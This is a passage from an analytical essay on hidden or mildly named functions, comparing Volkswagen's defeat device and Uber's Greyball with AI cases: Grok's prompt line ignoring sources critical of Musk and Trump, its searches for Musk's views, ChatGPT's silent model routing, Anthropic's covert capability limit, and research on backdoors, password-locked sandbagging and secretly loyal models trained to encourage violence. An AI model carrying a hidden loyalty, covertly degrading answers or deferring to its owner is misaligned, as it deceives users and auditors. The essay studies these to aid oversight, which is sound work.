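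An earlier meta-analysis concluded that ignorance is mainly due to selfishness, because people who stay ignorant tend to take the option that pays them more. Tho Pesch and colleagues reply that people who haven't looked have no reason to choose anything else, so their choice says little about why they didn't look. That seems right, but there is still evidence of a self-serving motive, since 16.96 per cent of participants were generous when they could see everything and selfish when they had the option not to. Another 3.35 per cent switched the other way, so some of the switching is probably noise. About 61 per cent were generous both times.

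In these experiments looking took one click, and two thirds of the participants looked every time. Looking up the "acoustic condition" in Bosch's manual took far more effort, so inattention alone could have left a programmer ignorant. A programmer who suspected something would also have had the excuse that he thought the condition was about noise. But none of these experiments varied the name of anything, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that a name encourages people not to look.

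### Engineers under deadlines

Volkswagen's engineers worked with the software for about nine years, while participants in these studies spent minutes or hours on their tasks. The longer period could make a name matter more or less, and an experiment done in one sitting can't show which. Staff who see what a function does every day might stop noticing its name, so the name would no longer make the function seem milder. Or the name might help each new use of the software seem like a small extension of an old one, which is the slippery slope that Tenbrunsel and Messick described.

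Most participants judged strangers. People have more reason to welcome a flattering description of their own conduct, so the laboratory studies may understate the effect of a milder name on engineers judging themselves. But the engineers knew far more than the participants did, and knowledge reduced the influence of wording in Walker's studies. The participants also usually saw only one label each, while Volkswagen's staff used both "cycle beating" and "acoustic function", so many of them would have had the plain description in mind.

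Professional training may offer some protection against the influence of wording. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* describes a study in which judges, attorneys and people without legal training read about harmful acts in either plain or gruesome language. The gruesome version led lay readers to judge the acts more harshly, but had no detectable effect on the judges' and attorneys' moral ratings. Engineers may be less protected, because they get little practice in judging wrongdoing, while judges practise setting aside the way a case is told. An engineer's expertise would help him see what the code does, so it would protect him more against a name that hides facts than against one that softens them.

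There are also simpler explanations than a harmless name for why people went along. Volkswagen's engineers had a deadline and their manager's orders, Bosch and Volkswagen had divided the work between them, and the Uber employees who spoke to the press feared retaliation. Bandura's theory includes the first two kinds of explanation as well as euphemism, since he would count obeying a manager as displaced responsibility and dividing the work as diffused responsibility. Fear for one's job can explain silence without his theory, because a frightened employee may see exactly what is wrong and keep quiet.

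All these explanations predict that staff would comply whatever the function was called, so the cases where staff objected are informative. Some employees at both Volkswagen and Uber saw a problem despite the harmless names. However, any employees whom a name fully reassured would have seen nothing to object to and left no record.

Fiat Chrysler's software is a rough comparison, since its plain labels evidently did not stop the work. Bosch employees allegedly warned about Fiat Chrysler's American diesels but not about Volkswagen's, which might suggest that people speak up more readily when a function has a plain name. But those warnings concerned different cars from the 500X, and the complaint does not connect them with what anyone called the software.

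## Grok's 2025 instructions on sources critical of Musk and Trump

In February 2025, users of the chatbot Grok found an instruction worded as plainly as Bosch's labels for the Fiat 500X. Elon Musk's company xAI, which offers Grok on his social network X and on a separate website, withdrew the instruction almost at once.

Developers guide a chatbot partly through its *system prompt*, standing instructions written in plain language that the model receives along with the user's question and that users normally do not see. An employee can change the prompt in minutes without retraining the model. Some of Grok's instructions concerned its web search results.

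### The line about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Musk called it "maximally truth-seeking". Some of its answers embarrassed him. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), Grok called Musk the biggest purveyor of misinformation and put Donald Trump first when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty.

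Al-Sibai's *Get Grokked* describes how a user that weekend asked Grok who the "biggest disinformation spreader" on X was and demanded to see its instructions. The instructions included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat traced the screenshots to an X user called "Wyatt Walls". The Latin Times reproduced the user's post, which showed the line in the part of the prompt that returns search results.

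A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, because a model can make up a plausible prompt. But Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, confirmed that the line was real.

The line told Grok to ignore one group of search results, so a user who asked about misinformation got an answer based on the remaining sources. The user could not tell from the answer what was missing. The line did not dictate an opinion of Musk or alter anything the model had learned in training. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Grok's answers with and without the line, so it is unclear how much the line changed them. When Fortune asked about misinformation for an article of 24 February, presumably after xAI had removed the line, Grok replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

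### xAI's explanation

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports Babuschkin's account. He wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company, thinking it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI, a competitor, and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He added that xAI reverted the change once users pointed it out and that "Elon was not involved at any point".

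Babuschkin's account explains how the line got into the prompt but not what it was for, since he did not say whom or what the employee thought it would help. xAI never claimed that the line made Grok more accurate, so the account isn't a cover story like Volkswagen's talk of driving patterns. Babuschkin said the instruction was "obviously not in line with our values".

He also said that the company's review had missed the change before a larger update went live, according to The Decoder. So at least one other person probably had a chance to see it. The two statements are compatible, since a reviewer can easily miss one line in a large update, but the employee was then not the only one at fault.

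No public evidence shows that Musk or any other manager ordered the change. Outsiders can't confirm that they didn't, because the denial comes from the company, and neither the employee's account nor xAI's internal records are public. The quick reversal is consistent with an unauthorised change, but also with an approved one that xAI withdrew because users had noticed it. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that an employee guessed what Musk would like. In that case Babuschkin's denial would be true, and the instruction would still have served to protect Musk's reputation.

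Babuschkin argued that the episode showed "the system is working as it should", because xAI kept its prompts open. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this was only meant to keep the text from slipping into answers by accident. That is a reasonable aim, and users did get the text by asking. But xAI had not published the prompt at that time, so "open" meant only that a persistent user could extract it.

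### Why the two names gave it away

A chatbot that answers from web searches needs rules about sources. xAI later found that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". Accusations against public figures can spread in the same way, so a search may return many repetitions of one claim that look like independent evidence. A company may also have legal reasons to be careful about calling living people dishonest.

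The February line served none of these aims, because it filtered sources by their conclusions. It would have excluded a careful study that counted Musk's false posts but allowed an anonymous post defending him.

The names made the purpose even clearer. Anyone worried about unreliable accusations would worry about those against other politicians and executives too, but the line protected only xAI's owner and the president he supported. Without the names, Grok would have had to ignore every source that accuses anyone of spreading misinformation. It could then hardly have answered questions about misinformation, which the author can't have wanted. Like Volkswagen's distance curves, the names make no sense for the harmless purpose.

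xAI handled the death penalty answers differently that week. It added an instruction that kept Grok from commenting on death penalty cases. The embarrassment again concerned Trump, and Musk too according to Nolan, but the new rule applied to everyone, and a chatbot has good reason not to nominate people for execution.

A hypothetical general rule on accusations might have read, "When a source accuses a person of spreading misinformation, check whether it cites specific statements and shows that they are false." This rule would have excluded the weakest sources critical of Musk and kept the well-documented ones. A reviewer could have approved it without asking who had prompted it.

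A broader rule can be harder to judge. In early July 2025, xAI added an instruction to Grok's public prompts to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Users soon accused the chatbot of a renewed rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). The instruction names nobody and is partly sensible, since opinion pieces do have a slant. But much of the criticism of Musk and Trump comes from journalists, so the rule could have had some of the same effect as the February line. A reviewer who saw only the text could not tell whether its author wanted better sourcing or gentler treatment of certain people. The reviewer would have to run the same questions with and without the rule and check whether it made answers more favorable to Musk and Trump than to other people.

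MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* quotes the next sentence of the prompt, "No need to repeat this to the user." A developer might add this to avoid a tedious disclaimer in every answer. It also meant that users who had not read the prompt would not learn that Grok was discounting some of its sources.

### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X brought up "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours, often in replies to people who had asked about something else. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the account's prompt. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, it said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies and core values. The change also circumvented xAI's existing review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

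xAI did not identify the person or explain what the change was meant to achieve. As in February, its explanation was about permission. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* connected the two episodes as signs of possible political meddling with Grok's answers. They could equally be signs of lax control over who could edit the prompt, and xAI's public statements don't let anyone decide between the two. Either way, the second incident came less than three months after Babuschkin had said that the system was working.

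The May change was easier to notice than the February one because it put a claim into unrelated conversations, and it was obvious within hours. The February line made Grok leave out sources, and it came to light only because somebody asked for the instructions. Removing sources would therefore suit a developer who wanted to favour someone quietly better than adding claims would.

In its statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It also planned stricter checks on employees' edits and a team to monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day, as The Decoder reported.

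### How well published prompts worked as a check

Publication had some effect. Journalists could quote the July instruction about the media because xAI had put it in a public prompt.

Late on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the software behind Grok's account on X, and over the next 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed outdated instructions that the update had brought back by mistake. The company looked for the harmful instructions by removing some and comparing the results. It identified three, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

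The programmer and blogger Simon Willison looked for that sentence in the published history of Grok's prompts and did not find it. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he noted that xAI updated the public collection by hand and recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. xAI may simply have forgotten the old instructions, as its own explanation suggests. But a published prompt is useful as a check only if the chatbot actually runs on it, and outsiders had to take xAI's word for that.

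The same post described a user's failed attempt to get the system prompt out of Grok 4 Heavy, a version available on a $300-a-month plan. Willison first took this for a deliberate block, then added that it might be a display fault. He also said the fragments of prompt that Grok Heavy showed might have come from a web search that found the ordinary version's prompt. He concluded that outsiders couldn't tell.

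### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

After Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer, and Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder reported that other users saw similar searches on abortion and the First Amendment.

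xAI's explanation of 15 July, which Willison quotes, was that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. Knowing that it was xAI's product, it searched for what the company or Musk had said, in order "to align itself with the company". xAI said it had adjusted the prompts and shared the details on GitHub.

This explanation is plausible because it requires only that the model had learned who owns it, not that anyone had instructed it to consult Musk. It is also convenient for xAI, because it means nobody at the company has to answer for the searches. If it is correct, a chatbot can defer to its owner even though nobody wrote a covert function, and a system prompt with no instruction to defer doesn't prove that the chatbot's answers are even-handed. Users found out because Grok displayed its searches. If the model had absorbed Musk's opinions in training, there would have been no searches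 for them to see.

An earlier change in Grok's answers is harder to explain. In April 2025, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X and instead called the question difficult and inconclusive. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both gave this answer even when the reporter rephrased the question, and he suspected that the change was intentional. The cautious answer is defensible, since such a ranking would need data that few people have. But it also benefited Musk and Trump in roughly the way the February instruction could have, and this time users had no visible instruction to object to. xAI was not yet publishing its prompts, so it is unclear whether the company had changed an instruction, the model's training or something else.

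### A test before the 2026 elections

By early 2026 Musk and xAI were advertising Grok's slant. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* quoted a spokesperson who called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence". Musk shared a comparison in which Grok answered "No" when asked whether Trump was racist, while its competitors declined to give a yes or no. Because the company advertises this slant, it is not covert, although users can't learn from the slogan which sources Grok ignores.

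In October 2026 the research studio Convovo, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, tested which candidates Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol would recommend in the American midterm elections, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026). Using the programming interface through which other companies build on the models, the researchers asked about 479 races three times each, with web search on, and demanded one name. Grok refused 375 times out of 1,437. When it chose a major-party candidate, it chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 answers, about 92 per cent. GPT chose the Democrat in about 97 per cent. The consumer apps declined to answer the same question.

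The researchers then switched off search and gave Grok the candidates' names and parties. Grok now refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Because the test changed two things, it does not strictly prove that search was the cause, but Parikh concluded that Grok's search terms and sources determined its choices. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 per cent of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23 per cent. Grok also used nonpartisan election sites, searched for both candidates more often than GPT did, and was more willing to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal.

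This test measured party preference, not favour towards Musk or Trump, and it does not show that anyone instructed Grok to prefer Republicans. It does suggest that Grok's answers can depend largely on its choice of sources, which the February line interfered with. The researchers wrote no system prompt, yet every request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens (the word fragments that models process) that they could neither read nor remove. These may only be directions for using the search tool, but they amount to several hundred words, enough to include an instruction like the February line, which had about ten. xAI describes its published prompts as those for the Grok chat assistant and the account on X, and does not mention the programming interface.

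In a smaller sample of 30 races without search, GPT still chose Democrats in 24, and Parikh concluded that its preference was "in the weights", the numbers that training adjusts. If a company trained a secret loyalty to its owner into a model, that loyalty would also be in the weights. Users and reviewers would not find it in the prompts, even if the company published them in full. Outsiders would have to infer it from a large number of answers, as Parikh did with GPT's preference for Democrats.

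## AI safety measures that treat some users differently without telling them

xAI's February instruction named the two people it protected, so anyone who read it could guess its purpose. Most special rules in AI services are harder to judge, because they have good reasons behind them and users often don't learn when one has applied. Somebody who wanted to hide a covert function in a chatbot could place it among them.

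### ChatGPT's switch to a different model

In September 2025, ChatGPT's paying users could choose which of OpenAI's models they talked to. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that OpenAI would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a question at length before answering, and OpenAI said its tests showed that they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

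By the end of the month, subscribers were complaining on Reddit. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that ChatGPT was switching them away from their chosen model whenever a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive. According to The Decoder, users also identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI's announcement had not mentioned.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a "new safety routing system". He said it could switch individual messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

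OpenAI had announced the plan and its reason in advance, which Volkswagen never did. But the example in the announcement was acute distress, and The Decoder noted that Turley's statement extended the switching to any conversation on sensitive or emotional topics. Users saw no notice on the screen when a switch happened. A user who got an unusually stiff answer might have blamed the model they had chosen, and would have had no particular reason to ask which one was active.

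OpenAI could have defended not telling people in distress, since a notice that the system had flagged their message might have stopped them from writing more. That argument doesn't apply to someone with a legal question or a sad short story. Users could check a single message by asking ChatGPT, if OpenAI gave it accurate information about the switch, but they could not check which topics counted as sensitive or how often the system misjudged a conversation.

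On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to handle distress better. According to *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced the responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. This improvement reduces the need to secretly switch users to another model, at least for those who use the default model.

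### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It offered Fable 5 to everyone. It offered Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, only to vetted organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) put the number of partners in the programme at roughly 200.

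Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, programs that check whether a request belongs to a forbidden category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, lists cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) among these categories. When a classifier flags a request in the app, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. Developers using the programming interface get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted in to switching models automatically.

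Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that the company had set the classifiers cautiously to release the model quickly. It said the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests and were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

Some users encountered them much more often. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 programming tasks, Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9 per cent of attempts, according to Anthropic. It scored 84.3 per cent, against 88 per cent for Mythos 5 and 82.7 per cent for Opus 4.8. A programmer with similar work would have paid for Fable 5 but, in about a fifth of tasks, seen a notice of the switch and received part of the work from the older model.

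What a customer gets depends partly on the subject of the request and partly on who the customer is. Uber's Greyball also used a list of accounts, but Anthropic has published that its list exists and why, and the organisations on it know they are listed. Outsiders can therefore check that the two tiers exist. It is harder to check whether the unrestricted model is as dangerous as Anthropic says, because the public version performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Independent researchers need special access to test the model without its safeguards, and Anthropic decides who gets that access.

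Anthropic kept this arrangement in September. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the pair as the same model with different levels of safeguards. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1*, organisations get Mythos 5.1 through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, and Anthropic developed the life sciences programme in coordination with the US government. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI also planned to limit the strongest cyber features of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

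Because Anthropic announced each block, customers could complain about the mistaken ones, and Anthropic presented the changes to its safeguards as a response to their feedback. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It claimed 60 per cent fewer false alarms in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, partly because the public model can now look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. The percentages are Anthropic's own, but users can compare them with the blocks they see.

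### The limit that Fable 5's users could not see

One of Fable 5's safeguards worked differently at launch. Anthropic did not want the model to help others build the most advanced language models, and the first version of the system card announced a measure to prevent this that would "not be visible to the user". Willison (2026) quoted the passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Its examples of such work were the pipelines that feed data into a model's first training stage, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips.

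When the measure detected such a request, Fable 5 still answered, but less well than it could have. The card listed three possible methods. Anthropic could alter the prompt before the model processed it. It could use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which is extra training that adjusts a small number of the model's weights. According to the card, Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model, although some reports described the measure as a hidden switch to a weaker one.

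In the card's section on the model's welfare, Anthropic reported that early prototypes caused "repeated reasoning failures", which it noticed because they came with signs of apparent distress. It reported that the launched version did not increase those signs.

Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. On average, it would have weakened about three answers in every 10,000, and users would not have known which. Outsiders learned of the measure only because Anthropic described it in one paragraph of a 319-page document.

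The reaction was quick and widespread (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, joked that a researcher using AI against Alzheimer's disease would find the model "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI part. Anthropic's description of the targets suggests that the measure would rarely have affected such a researcher, but nobody could have confirmed that without a notice.

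Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It now sends requests of this kind to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, as it does with requests about cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic's explanation, which Willison quoted, was that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and this takes time to get right. The company could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. It told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. So the secrecy benefited the many customers whom a broader, visible classifier might now catch by mistake.

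### Safety or competition

Critics questioned the limit's purpose as well as its secrecy. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* summarised the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to stop its models from helping competitors. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, told his followers that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that he proposed the reverse, with the laboratory that has the leading model giving up its use for frontier AI development and everyone else having access.

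Anthropic's stated reason was that the model could speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. The company had published the same concern in a risk report in February 2026, four months before the release, so it did not invent the reason in response to critics. Volkswagen had no such earlier record of its "driving patterns" explanation.

The trigger only partly fits the reason. It depended on the subject of a request, so it would have weakened answers to careful and careless laboratories equally. That makes sense if Anthropic worried about the overall pace of AI development, which it also said it did. But a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have chosen the same subjects. Anthropic noted in the system card that its terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and that rule protects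 its business whether or not a competitor is careless.

The two motives call for nearly the same software, so the classifier's code would not show which one mattered more. Anthropic's use of its own model doesn't show this either, because a company that believes it is the most careful developer has a sincere reason to exempt itself. Making the limit visible leaves the motive just as unclear, but customers who run into it can now see what Anthropic refuses and dispute it, or buy from another company.

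### Triggers that researchers train into models

The safeguards in Fable 5 are mostly separate programs that check requests. Researchers have also trained triggers into models themselves, openly and for purposes they regard as good. They usually use the same method attackers use to plant a *backdoor*. They train the model on examples that pair a secret input with an unusual output, until it produces that output whenever the input appears and otherwise behaves normally.

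The oldest of these purposes is proof of ownership. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to give arbitrary labels to a set of abstract pictures. An unrelated model would almost never give the same labels, so an owner who suspected theft could test the disputed model on the pictures and count the matches. The owner could also publish a cryptographic commitment beforehand, a value that reveals nothing about the pictures but prevents anyone from swapping them later.

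Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. The publisher chooses a secret key and trains the model to answer it with a fixed text. In tests on 11 models, the fingerprint survived when users trained the model further for their own purposes. Outsiders can check the publisher's claim to own the model only after the publisher reveals the key, and a thief can then train the response away. Partly for this reason, Nasery and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, developed a way to put thousands of fingerprints into one model, so that an owner can use a different key in each dispute.

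Before that disclosure, an outsider who found the odd response would have only the publisher's word that it was harmless. A fixed text is harmless in itself, but the training would work just as well for a different response. In experiments, researchers have used similar methods to give models a secret loyalty.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to perform like much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. They wanted to know whether a developer testing a model for dangerous abilities would notice abilities that the model did not show. Because the researchers had locked the models themselves, they could compare the abilities a tester recovered with those the models had.

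The model performed weakly on ordinary prompts without the password. Further training usually restored the hidden ability, often with only a few good examples of the task, and sometimes also unlocked abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password. This could help a regulator or an auditor who can train a copy of the model, but it offers little to customers who can only send messages, as was the case for Fable 5's users.

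The third technique uses a secret prompt to make a model safer. Some companies let customers train a model further on their own examples, and a customer can undo the model's safety training by including a few harmful ones. *BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the company add its own safety examples, each beginning with a secret prompt. The model learns to refuse harmful requests when the prompt is present, and the company then puts the prompt in front of every conversation on its service. As few as 11 safety examples were enough in the paper's tests.

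Here the trigger is always on, so the company doesn't treat some users worse than others. The trigger is a prompt that only the company knows, and it is meant to protect the public from a customer who wants a harmful model. The prompt has to stay secret because a customer who knew it could include it in the harmful examples and undo the protection. The customer could see that the model still refuses, but not why. Anyone who obtained the weights without the prompt would have a model without this protection.

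### The arguments for and against secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that a visible block helps an attacker learn. If a system refuses to give instructions for attacking a power station, the attacker learns that this wording fails and can keep changing it until, perhaps, a request gets through. If the system gives no sign that it has detected the attack, the attacker has to judge this from the answers alone, which is slow and needs expertise. Uber could make the same argument for deceiving card thieves. It also applies to distillation, since a competitor may train on subtly worse answers for weeks before noticing.

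This argument was weaker for Fable 5 than it sounds. The system card listed the subjects that the hidden limit covered, and a rival laboratory with a large budget was quite likely to read it. The laboratory could then have given Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same engineering problems and become suspicious if Fable 5, the stronger model, did worse. The secrecy could still have hindered the laboratory, which would have had to distrust every answer on those subjects. But it more thoroughly deceived users who never read the card, such as students and small companies, because they would have had no warning.

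A mistake also harms users more when they can't see it. A programmer whose harmless request is refused loses a few minutes and asks elsewhere, but one who receives deliberately weakened code may build on it, and will probably blame the model or themselves. Earlier in 2026, developers had complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made it perform worse. Once customers know that a company sometimes weakens answers on purpose, they have reason to suspect it has done so whenever the quality drops, even when the cause is an ordinary fault.

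Hiding a safety measure also makes it harder for a company to discover its own mistakes. The false alarms in biology led to complaints and then to a correction, but a hidden measure that wrongly weakened answers about medical software would produce hardly any complaints. Customers could not have contradicted Anthropic's own estimate of 0.03 per cent.

Not telling users would also hide misuse. An employee could add a subject to the list, such as criticism of the company or questions about a competitor's products, and affected users would still see only an answer that wasn't very good. The published description would still be accurate about the original purpose, as Uber's account of fraud prevention was. When blocks are visible, affected users have evidence of each refusal and can compare their experiences, as ChatGPT's subscribers did.

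A company can refuse requests openly and still use logs to find people who probe its system, such as somebody who tried 50 versions of the same forbidden request. Anthropic made 30-day data retention a condition of using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to help it detect new kinds of attack and reduce false positives, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Retention reduces privacy, and customers in regulated industries had been able to opt out of it with earlier models.

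Companies can also tell users that a rule exists and when it has applied, without revealing exactly what triggers it. Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology classifiers have worked this way from the start, and in more than 1,000 hours of testing before the release, testers found no universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on any request. Those tests measured how well the classifiers stop attackers. To find out whether they also block people they shouldn't, an outside tester would have to send many harmless requests on a range of subjects and count the refusals, which is possible only when the refusals are visible.

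## Experiments with AI models given a secret loyalty

Anthropic described its hidden limit on Fable 5 in the model's system card, so people who read the card knew about it. Somebody who trained a model to favour a particular person would have good reason to hide it. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has told its operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. In a summary of the paper, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, they add that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose.

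### Who could give a model a secret loyalty

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described the political danger of secretly loyal AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). A leader who wants to seize power normally depends on many people, some of whom may refuse to help. If AI systems did much of those people's work and secretly favoured the leader, fewer people could refuse. Lamerton and Roger took up this argument in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), for which they built the first models with such a loyalty and tested whether auditors could find it.

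Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, worries most about states and the leaders of AI companies. Senior executives and technical leads can access the training systems, use versions of a model that lack the usual refusals, and evade monitoring. They will also be among the last people to lose their jobs to AI. Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI can do AI research by itself.

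In Banerjee's scenario, the insider uses an AI system that does research to train the loyalty, because the work would probably be too hard for one person. Somebody with authority over post-training might also get colleagues to do parts of the work by giving them a harmless description of it.

### Why the work could look ordinary

In post-training, a company shows a model many examples of good answers, or has people and other models judge which of two answers is better. Some staff write the guidelines for these answers, some choose the questions, and others write or rate the answers. Much of this work concerns safety and quality.

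Suppose an employee writes 50 sample answers to questions about allegations against politicians, following a guideline not to present unproven claims as fact. All 50 may be fair, but she can't tell from them whether the full set contains the same kind of answer for every politician or mostly for one.

Bosch's programmers were in a similar position, since the carmaker set the limits that made their code recognise a test. A post-training guideline can likewise be fair to everyone even if the examples are selected with a bias. A reviewer who reads only the guideline would miss that bias, and needs at least a count of the examples by subject and person.

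An investigator could read Volkswagen's distance curves out of a car years later, but nobody can recover a list of training examples from a model's weights. An investigation therefore depends on the company having kept the data and a record of who ordered it. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends auditable records of training data and filters that check for tampering.

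### Three harmless explanations and what would expose them

An insider could say that the training data are meant to make the model cautious on sensitive topics. A reviewer would see sample answers that avoid speculating about an allegation or point out that no court has ruled on it. To check for bias, the reviewer can put other people's names into the same questions and see whether the answers become blunter. The reviewer can also test praise, because a model that avoids judging whether a politician is corrupt should also avoid calling him honest. Different answers about two people don't prove bias, because perhaps only one of them is on trial, and a company has legal reasons to be careful about trials. If that is the reason, the model should be equally careful about anyone on trial.

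The reliability of sources is easier to check because outsiders can measure it. Here the reviewer would see examples of the model relying on some publications and disregarding others, perhaps with a list of ratings. The ratings should reflect each publication's record of errors, so two with similar records should get similar ratings. The reviewer can also test whether the model disregards a low-rated publication when it reports something favourable about the person in question. xAI's February 2025 instruction to Grok would have failed this test. Dates can also help, for example if a publication's rating fell just after it investigated somebody powerful.

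Partly true explanations are the difficult case. Some of a politician's critics are unreliable, so every entry on a list of bad sources could be justified even if the list omits equally unreliable supporters. A reviewer who checks only the entries would approve the list.

Protection against abuse is the best excuse for secrecy, since people who harass or defraud others could learn from published rules. The reviewer would see the model refusing to help somebody harass a person, impersonate them or find their home address. The data would show bias if they also treated as abuse a journalist's request for help with a politician's published accounts, or a citizen's request for help drafting a complaint. In Portland, the city learned more from the fact that 16 of Uber's 17 tagged accounts belonged to officials than from Uber's statements about fraud. A company may refuse to show a reviewer its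 exact criteria, but it should be able to produce the incidents that led to them. The reviewer can also send the model the same requests about somebody else and compare the answers.

A reviewer can make these checks without reading the model's weights, but must be able to see the whole data set and question the person who ordered it, even if that person is an executive. Kwon and colleagues recommend that companies set strict rules on access to the training process and apply them to executives too.

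### The 2026 experiment and its five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger gave extra training to three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a family of openly available language models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The aim was to make the models loyal to one politician, whom they don't name. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model was meant to encourage the user, even towards violence. In all other conversations it was meant to behave like a normal assistant.

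The loyalty worked about equally well in models of all three sizes. In new test conversations designed to trigger it, the models showed it about 70 per cent of the time. They showed it in at most 1 in 40 conversations where the user was not extreme, and at most 1 in 100 where the user supported a different politician.

The auditors had *black-box* access, so they could give the models text and read the replies but not look inside the models. Lamerton and Roger compared auditors who had different amounts of information. They tried five scripted techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the beginning of its answer for it, and collected 30 replies per technique from each model. They also used Petri, a program in which one AI model improvises conversations with another to bring out bad behaviour, and ran it 20 times per model at each level of information.

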